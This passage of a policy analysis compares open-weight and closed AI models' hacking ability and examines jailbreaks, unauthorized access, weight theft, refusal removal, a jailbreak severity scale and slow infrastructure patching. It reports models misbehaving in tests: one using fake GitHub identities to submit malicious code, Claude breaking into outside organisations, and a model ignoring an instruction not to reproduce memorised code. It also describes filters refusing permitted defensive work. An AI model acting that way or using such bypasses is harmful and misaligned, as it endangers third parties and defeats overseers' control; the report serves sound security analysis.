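Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's private exploit test but came first in A Security's. These results are compatible because finding a missing permission check on a website takes different skills from seizing control of a compiled program. Open models seem closest to closed ones on short tasks and furthest behind on long attacks. AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, as does Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found that the model did best on short, self-contained technical problems.

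The shorter estimates may be the better guide for a company worried about break-ins through its website, while the longer ones are more relevant to an operator worried about a model attacking a whole network by itself. None of the four main tests includes control equipment, which AISI tests separately.

Testers also differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's skill. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and controls what happens when it gets stuck. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus at finding harder bugs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. AISI did not tune its set-up for open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined attacker would have strong reason to do that tuning.

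Another tester found hardly any gap even earlier in the year. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten break-in scenarios based on flaws the testers had found themselves, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. However, AISI found that the newer GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.6. Ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive, but the result gives reason to doubt that one figure for the gap holds for every kind of target.

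Limits on tokens or time can change the ranking too. Models that use fewer tokens have an advantage under a token cap, as do faster models under a two-hour limit, and speed depends partly on the hardware. To check whether its token limit mattered for the narrow tasks, AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models. That makes the four-month figure more convincing, though AISI doesn't report a similar check for The Last Ones.

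A model may also score well because it remembers the answer. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of its successful runs, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. The instructions allowed this, but the test doesn't show how well the model would do on a utility's private software, which it has never seen. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Memory may also have helped on ExploitBench, since the benchmark's flaws are public and GLM-5.3 appeared months after it did. Memory can't explain the A Security result, because that company built its applications specially for the test.

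Public benchmarks may make open models look less far behind than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests of general ability and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of hacking, a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight. Open models can also look worse than they are, according to the same paper, because testers often use an outside company to run them and that company may run them badly. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers.

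Refusals can also distort the comparison. CAISI turned off the outer safeguards on the American models when it measured their skill, because refusals would otherwise have made them fail tasks they could do. This is the right way to measure the capability gap, but it means the scores are for models the public can't get. People limited to public services would get the safeguarded versions, so the best open model might already be the most useful to them.

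### The gap between closed developers

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested such a model in 16 days. Work on it must have been well under way before Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic's decisions about access in April could not have delayed it much.

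GPT-5.5 still trailed Mythos Preview in exploit-writing when CAISI later tested both with their outer safeguards off. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible abilities and GPT-5.5 achieved 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but the margins of error overlap, so neither was clearly ahead. Anthropic therefore kept its lead in exploit-writing, the skill that worried it most, for longer than 16 days.

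OpenAI may have closed the rest of the gap by June. Axios reported on 23 June that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That was 11 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced and two weeks after Mythos 5 came out. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to CAISI's account of the Kimi K3 tests.

The gap between versions of one model can be as large as the gap between companies. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the April version AISI had tested first. Glasswing partners also received the later version, so a rival that matched the April one would still have been behind the model defenders were using.

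Because the gap between closed developers is short, restrictions have to work at several companies at once. OpenAI had its own safeguards and vetted who could use its most permissive versions, so the short gap didn't make the skill available to everyone. If one of these companies had released an equally skilled model with weak safeguards, attackers could have had it within weeks, long before GLM-5.3.

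### What the models cost to run

Open-weight models have mostly been cheaper than the closed models they match. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

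A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models always solved. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone running the weights on private hardware would pay for machines and electricity instead, so the real saving could be larger or smaller.

Low prices matter partly because they let an attacker try more times. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 10% per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Repeated runs of a cheap, unreliable model can therefore replace some uses of an expensive, reliable one. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a defended network a failed attempt may set one off and lead the owner to close the way in, so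 retrying works less well there.

Exploits for known flaws can also be cheap. Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of the model, public information about two such flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers knew what to ask for and which flaws to combine, so a novice would probably have spent more.

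An open model can cost more to use than a closed one. In A Security's test, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, but GLM-5.3, also open, cost $10.49, slightly more than the $9.54 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest closed model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85. These figures leave out some of the work, including the initial search for leads, so a full scan would cost more.

### What would lengthen or shorten the gap

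The fall in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 suggests that the gap is shrinking, but CAISI's results look steadier. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in June and GLM-5.3 about the same in August. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, so Z.ai had to make a large jump that summer to stay four months behind. In July, AISI had declined to predict whether open models would make such a jump.

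Z.ai made its jump through later training alone, which suggests others could follow quickly. Iozzo had seen a similar jump in the spring, when GLM-5.1 matched Opus at finding bugs although it shared a base model with the weaker GLM-5. The two GLM models were released less than two months apart, according to Epoch AI. A developer that already has a strong base model may therefore need only a couple of months of further training to gain a lot of hacking skill. Distillation could speed this up, and so could better harnesses, which would improve models people have already downloaded.

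A chip shortage among Chinese developers could lengthen the gap, especially if the next advance depends on a much larger base model. These developers could also lengthen it by holding back weights for longer than Z.ai's two weeks or by following Moonshot in removing hacking material from training, though one developer doing so alone would change little. Another jump in frontier capability would also widen the gap until open models caught up again.

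The measured gap also depends on when closed developers release their models. If a company finishes a model in January and keeps it private until April, an open model that matches it in August is four months behind by release date and seven by completion date. The company's engineers can use all seven months to look for flaws, but outside defenders get only four. A developer that delays access for vetted partners therefore shortens those partners' head start, unless the delay also slows its competitors.

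## How access controls fail while the restricted model is still ahead

Attackers don't have to wait for a rival developer to catch up if they can reach the restricted model. A gang might bypass the safeguards on the public version, use an approved user's access or steal the weights, and defenders would then lose their head start against that gang. In 2026, people bypassed safeguards and gained access to a restricted model within days of launch, although the confirmed cases mostly involved researchers and hobbyists.

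### Jailbreaks of public models

A jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks only a single behaviour. Someone who gets past Fable 5's trained refusals may still be blocked by separate classifiers, which check both the requests and the model's answers.

This distinction was behind a dispute the week Fable 5 came out. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only public information, and that bypassing the refusals had not disabled the classifiers. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on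 Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Refusals are evidently getting harder to bypass, but Hall counted jailbreaks of all kinds, so the count doesn't show that anyone unlocked Fable 5's hacking skills.

Amazon researchers bypassed the classifiers within three days of launch, which led to the government's June order. But Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the one exploit involved, even its small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong.

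AISI's results are more worrying. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which says that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked on a limited range of requests.

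In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch. GPT-5.5 was then on general sale and not far behind Mythos Preview, so a criminal with the same jailbreak could have had something close to the restricted model four months before GLM-5.3. But AISI's testers are experts, and a criminal would have had to experiment from accounts that OpenAI could ban. There is no public sign that anyone else found the jailbreak. OpenAI has since updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version held.

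Safeguards can also weaken without anyone changing them, because attack methods improve. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks in closed models.

### Unapproved users and careless approved ones

Vetted access leaves no public version to jailbreak, but the developer has to rely on every partner and contractor to be honest and secure. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private online chat gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, so the restriction gave no head start against this group. They were still using the model regularly when Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and they proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to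 SiliconANGLE (2026).

Part of the failure to keep unauthorized users out of Mythos lay with someone Anthropic had given access to its models. One member of the group had permission to evaluate them for an outside company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group had reportedly used other unreleased Anthropic models before.

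The known harm was small. Members of the group said they only wanted to try the model, and they used it for tasks such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they kept to harmless tasks to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Monitoring for hacking requests is unlikely to detect an unauthorized user who is building a website, and a more malicious user could wait and then do all the hacking in one afternoon. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond one supplier's systems. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

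Officials reportedly feared that a China-linked group had access, which would be much more serious, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it did. Sophisticated attackers are willing to work through an American company's service, as state-backed hackers did with Claude in 2025. Criminals also sell one another stolen API keys, the codes that let software use somebody's paid account, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A key to an approved Mythos account would be valuable to thieves. OpenAI's rule about approved internet addresses should make a stolen key less useful, although it wouldn't stop a dishonest employee.

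An honest approved user can also lose control of the model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that while AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Claude broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's own tests as early as April, and that the company found out only in late July.

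### Theft of the weights

Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 could run it like an open-weight model, on private machines with no classifiers, no monitoring and no account to ban. If the thief published the weights, everyone else could do the same.

A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that to prevent the theft of model weights, developers would need to invest far more in security than they were on course to. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights from a developer and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. It then defines five levels of security, with sample protections for each. A company could therefore be reasonably safe from a ransomware gang but still vulnerable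 to a foreign intelligence service.

A thief could also take the knowledge of how to train such a model. According to a later RAND study, this knowledge is harder to protect than the weights because it is spread around an organisation, not stored in a few large files. Stealing it would shorten the capability gap but not bypass it as stolen weights would, because the thief would still need the computing power to train a model.

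No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public, but this is only mildly reassuring. A government that had stolen them would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know. Anthropic took more than three months to notice break-ins by its own models, even though they weren't trying to hide from it as a spy would.

### Repairing a closed model and an open one

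A closed developer that discovers a jailbreak can ban the accounts involved, retrain its filters or switch the model off. In the Amazon case, Anthropic had the new classifier ready within the 18 days that the government's order lasted, and nobody could exploit the bypass during that time because the model was offline. If Fable 5 had stayed online, the bypass might have worked for most of that period. Anthropic has since promised to start emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports, and security researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne.

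All of this depends on finding out that access controls have failed. Anthropic learned of the Amazon bypass because researchers reported it, whereas the group using Mythos Preview continued for two weeks.

Z.ai planned some similar controls for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that the company would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai can enforce that on its own service, but it cannot verify someone who runs a downloaded copy.

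The refusals built into the weights did not last long either. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got GLM-5.3 to comply with malicious requests in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against safeguarded Claude models. The 100% came from a copy whose weights they had altered to remove its refusals. Kumari reports that the alteration cut the refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and left the model's general scientific ability much the same. GLM-5.3-Flash held up slightly better and still refused 14% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware. Attackers didn't have to alter the weights themselves, because several developers published altered versions within days of the launch, which Z.ai cannot withdraw.

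Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can check these results. Claude would probably lose its refusals in much the same way if its weights got out, so the results don't show that Anthropic is better at training a model to refuse. Claude is protected because people can reach it only through Anthropic's service.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic called the Amazon finding narrow and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence", while officials stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Software security has had a common scale for rating flaws for years, but jailbreaks have none, probably because they mattered less when the models behind the safeguards were mediocre at hacking. Jailbreaks are also hard to rate because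 the same trick can be harmless on one model and dangerous on another.

Shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one before. CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier.

| Anthropic's criterion | What it measures | Closest CNAS criterion |
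|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works on | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | None |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Diffusion |
| None | Whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task | Depth |

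Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0 if Haiku 4.5 really could do the same thing. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score high on breadth, but low on discoverability while AISI kept it secret.

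The scale compares a jailbreak with other available tools, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the jailbreak itself doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

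By the same reasoning, a bypass that got Fable 5 to write a browser exploit became less serious on 28 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and ask it for one. This is the right way to measure what an attacker gains, but it also makes a developer's failures look milder as its competitors become more permissive. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to rate them. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and assess them.

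### What tighter filters cost defenders

Filters cannot separate attackers from defenders cleanly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. If 1,000 people asked a model to look for flaws in code and ten of them were attackers, one filter setting might block nine attackers and 50 defenders. Blocking the tenth attacker might mean blocking another 200 defenders. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

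Anthropic's published list of what the filters should do allows Fable 5 to fix known flaws, analyse logs and take malicious software apart to see how it works. The model may also find flaws that other widely available models can find, though many such requests fall within the safety margin. It should not write exploits, find flaws that only top experts would spot, or carry out security assessments of industrial control systems, which Anthropic counts as high-risk. A water company that wants to use the model to test its own pump controllers therefore has to apply for vetted access or hire somebody who has it.

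The filters also block work that the list permits. Log analysis and incident response both count as benign, but commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with them in July. Alex Stamos, quoted in BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), blames White House restrictions for making American models harder to use for defence. Those restrictions may be part of the cause, but the classifier Anthropic agreed with the government was for Fable 5, and Claude Opus reportedly refused Hugging Face too. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused another team's security requests.

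Nobody has published figures on how much defensive work or how many attacks the filters prevent. Since April, filters on exploit-writing have withheld less from attackers, who can now turn to GLM-5.3, while hindering defenders as much as before. Anthropic already accepts in principle that its limits on flaw-finding should change as other models improve, but Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit-writing as a category. That block is easier to justify for long, multi-stage attacks, where the best closed models remain well ahead, than for a browser exploit that GLM-5.3 can already write.

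## Whether fixes reach infrastructure before attackers catch up

In the months before GLM-5.3, defenders found far more flaws than maintainers could fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 629. Browser makers and administrators of well-run office networks can install a finished fix within days or weeks, but many operators of pumps, turbines and medical devices take months, and some of their equipment never gets a patch.

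### From a suspected flaw to a finished patch

A water company can install a fix only after someone has found the flaw, confirmed it, reported it, and written and released the fix. Project Glasswing sped up finding flaws far more than it sped up the later steps.

Anthropic reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, mostly in their own software. There seems to be no published total of how many they have fixed, but some individual results are encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. These companies own their code and can change it without persuading anyone else. The same is true of the business customers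 of Claude Security, who patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7. Their result supports the critics who favour wide access, because Opus 4.7 was on general sale.

Fixes to open-source software are slower but better documented. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software, and Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves part of the May count.

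| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the models flagged about 91 suspected flaws a day, Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers fixed about three. The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

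Much of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. Six outside security firms reproduce the suspected flaws, reassess their severity and write the reports. By November they had reviewed 6,376, a sixth of the total, and judged 94% of those real. The 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because normal use never reaches the faulty code. Claude also tends to overrate severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

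In October Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who had asked for all its findings. A month later its count of unchecked reports had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting many reported findings because they turned out to duplicate its other findings.

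The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, puts the number of fixes much lower. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the public ledger of individual findings listed only 217 fixes in November, 15 more than in September. Garrity calls this a staggering failure, but the ledger is probably out of date. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details there only after a waiting period, and its running total of fixes rose by about 200 over roughly the same months. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaw records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

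Garrity also thinks that flaws left waiting are increasingly likely to have been found by someone else. Some evidence for this is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, so an attacker could have found those flaws too. The sudden rise in duplicates in the ledger is poorer evidence, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of its own finding.

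Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity reads this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the count would also be low if defenders' head start had let fixes arrive before attackers could exploit the flaws.

### The maintainers' workload

Open-source maintainers were already busy before Glasswing's reports arrived. In April, Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, as saying that good AI-written reports had replaced the worthless ones, in numbers his team could barely handle. Maintainers of several other projects had the same experience. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to write patches. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had patched, out of 530 serious ones reported by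 then.

By October the cURL team was near its limit. Stenberg wrote in his weekly newsletter that it was receiving about ten new reports a day. He spent most of that week sorting, answering and dismissing them. There was also an emergency that week over a flaw in the programming language PHP.

The cURL team responded by giving up some secrecy. Normally a researcher reports a flaw privately, and the maintainer has about 90 days to fix it before anyone publishes the details. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Over 90% of the reports cURL receives fall below high severity. Stenberg hopes more people will help check the reports and fix the flaws, but concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them.

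Keeping flaws secret may help less than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, told Elektroniktidningen that embargoes are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day. If he is right, controlled release provides less time for fixes than intended, at least for flaws that are easier to find.

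Anthropic's newest service, OSS Scanner, launched in October, examines open-source projects for free and emails the findings without human review, leaving maintainers to check them. The quality of the findings seems to depend on the project. Professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). An engineer at OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said that a report with a working exploit attached is "basically job done", because he can verify it immediately.

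cURL got much less out of the scanner. In early November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of which Anthropic's own analysis rated low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and three weren't bugs at all. The last one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Two weeks later, 11 of the 41 real problems were still waiting for a fix.

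cURL is a hard test for a scanner, since many people had already searched its code with AI, and its team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. But a trivial report takes about as long to read as a serious one, sometimes longer when the text is padded. Stenberg says cURL may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor. The scanner is supposed to be for teams with time to spare, which leaves out the projects that most need help.

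### How a fix exposes the flaw

Open-source developers usually publish the corrected code before they ship it in a new version, so an attacker can read the change while every user still has the old version. Even users who install each update the day it appears cannot close this part of the patch gap. Makers of closed software such as Windows don't publish their code, so an attacker can only compare the old and new program files.

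Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take skilled people a long time. The ransomware WannaCry spread in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Anthropic's study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much AI had shortened that time.

The first test used 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. For each, Mythos Preview received the changed lines, Mozilla's severity rating, and the versions of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and no description of the flaw. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to show it had found the right flaw. It did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file. It built eight working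 exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two.

The median fix had been public for 19 days before Mozilla shipped it, so an attacker with Mythos Preview would have had more than two weeks to use the exploits that were quickest to develop. The tests covered one component, though, and an attacker would normally need further steps to take over a computer through the full browser.

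The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, without source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of them, and for eight it built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. The eight exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each, and no other model completed any. These flaws help only someone who already has an account on the machine, such as an attacker who has broken into a receptionist's computer at the water company. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated unlikely, so an operator who uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait may delay the wrong ones.

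Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half the flaws in each test, and few attackers had access to it in June, but by October attackers had access to GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on six consecutive Firefox releases, which were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each release, the model had only the information that was public when that version came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

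The model succeeded against all six targets. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model identified the security fixes by itself, although Mozilla describes them as routine improvements. Neither Z.ai nor any of the companies running the model for Epoch AI blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could make the same claim.

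Two details make the result less alarming. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so a newcomer should not expect to succeed with the first $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 rediscovered it in every attempt, but Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

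The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. This suggests that software makers can still make these attacks much more expensive. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

When defenders use a head start to find and fix flaws, they therefore increase the risk to anyone who doesn't install the fixes. If Brightgate uses Mythos Preview to find ten unknown flaws in its gateway and publishes ten fixes, an attacker can use GLM-5.3 to work out the flaws from the fixes instead of having to discover them, and the water company stays exposed for 92 days. Many of the flaws might have been found eventually anyway, but publishing fixes faster helps only the customers who can install them at that pace.

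Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. The cURL team doesn't have enough people to work in private, so it handles all but serious flaws in public. But the Firefox attacks show that a flaw can be more dangerous in combination with others than its own rating suggests.

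### How long infrastructure takes to patch

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically offers a new Windows patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Control equipment rarely has a comparable update system. Xiao and colleagues list the usual obstacles to updating industrial controllers and medical devices: fixed maintenance windows, software that only the vendor can change, and guarantees of uninterrupted service.

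A fix often has to go through an equipment manufacturer before infrastructure operators can install it. One of the serious flaws on Anthropic's list is in open62541, free code that lets industrial machines exchange data. When its maintainers publish a fix, the manufacturer that built open62541 into its controller has to adopt the new version, test it and issue its own update. A power company that uses the controller then waits for its next maintenance window to install the update. Anthropic warns that the fixes it counts may not be widely installed.

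Available surveys suggest that fixes take a long time to reach infrastructure, although none measures the delay precisely. Onyxia Cyber, a security company, asked 300 heads of security how fast they aim to fix critical flaws. Only 31.3% of those in critical infrastructure aimed for three days, compared with 61.4% in finance and 69.0% in IT, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). These figures are targets and probably cover office systems too, so actual fixes to control equipment are likely to take longer.

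SecurityWeek reported on a 2024 survey of 150 executives by TXOne, which sells security products for operational technology (OT). The survey found that 85% of their organisations did not patch OT systems regularly, and that most installed patches quarterly or less often. The most common reasons were a shortage of staff or expertise (48%), fear of disruption (47%), and a lack of vendor support or patch testing (43%). An AI model that finds flaws does little to solve these problems, though one that tests patches might help with the lack of testing.

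Staff shortages are especially severe in hospitals. Viakoo reported in June that the security company Darktrace had compared the 20 largest US hospital companies with the 20 largest US utilities. The median utility had the equivalent of 73 full-time employees with an OT security certificate, and the median hospital company had one. A small-town water company would be closer to the hospital figure.

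Sometimes no patch is available. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* found that 26% of OT security advisories in 2025 offered no patch and 25% gave the wrong severity score. ITPro's *Legacy kit behind vast majority of cyber attacks on utilities* links most attacks on utilities to old equipment, which vendors are also most likely to have stopped supporting. A manufacturer may have gone out of business, or may no longer employ anyone who understands a 20-year-old controller.

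Slow patching was a problem long before Mythos Preview. SecureWorld puts the median time from the publication of a flaw to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025. If an operator installs all available fixes once every 91 days, and fixes come out at random times in between, about three-quarters of them will still be uninstalled 24 days after release. Such an operator was already patching too slowly to keep ahead of human attackers. Faster exploit-writing makes its position worse, but keeping a new AI model from attackers for a few months would not have made it safe.

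### What a five-month head start leaves exposed

A simple illustration shows how much depends on patching speed. It uses assumed speeds, because none of these surveys provides one. Suppose that the number of systems without a particular patch halves every *h* months. After a head start of *t* months, the share still exposed is:

exposed share = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

About five months passed between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The infrastructure operators who joined Glasswing in June had about three months before that release.

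| Unpatched systems halve every | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 5 months | Exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 84% | 75% | 56% |
| 36 months | 94% | 91% | 82% |

A five-month head start is plenty for systems in the first row, such as a well-run office network. In the last row, nine in ten systems are still exposed when attackers catch up, and doubling the head start would protect less than another tenth of them. Opinions can reasonably differ about the middle row, where 75% of systems are still exposed. Protecting the other quarter is worth a good deal if the systems belong to hospitals.

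The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so patching twice as fast does as much good as doubling the head start. An operator who cuts the halving time from 12 months to 6 has 56% exposed after five months, the same as if Anthropic and every rival had held back for ten. Faster patching also helps with the next flaw, whereas developers have to arrange a new delay for every new model.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

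- *The patch exists on the first day.* If finding the flaw and writing the patch take two of the five months, operators have three months left, and the middle row rises from 75% to 84%.
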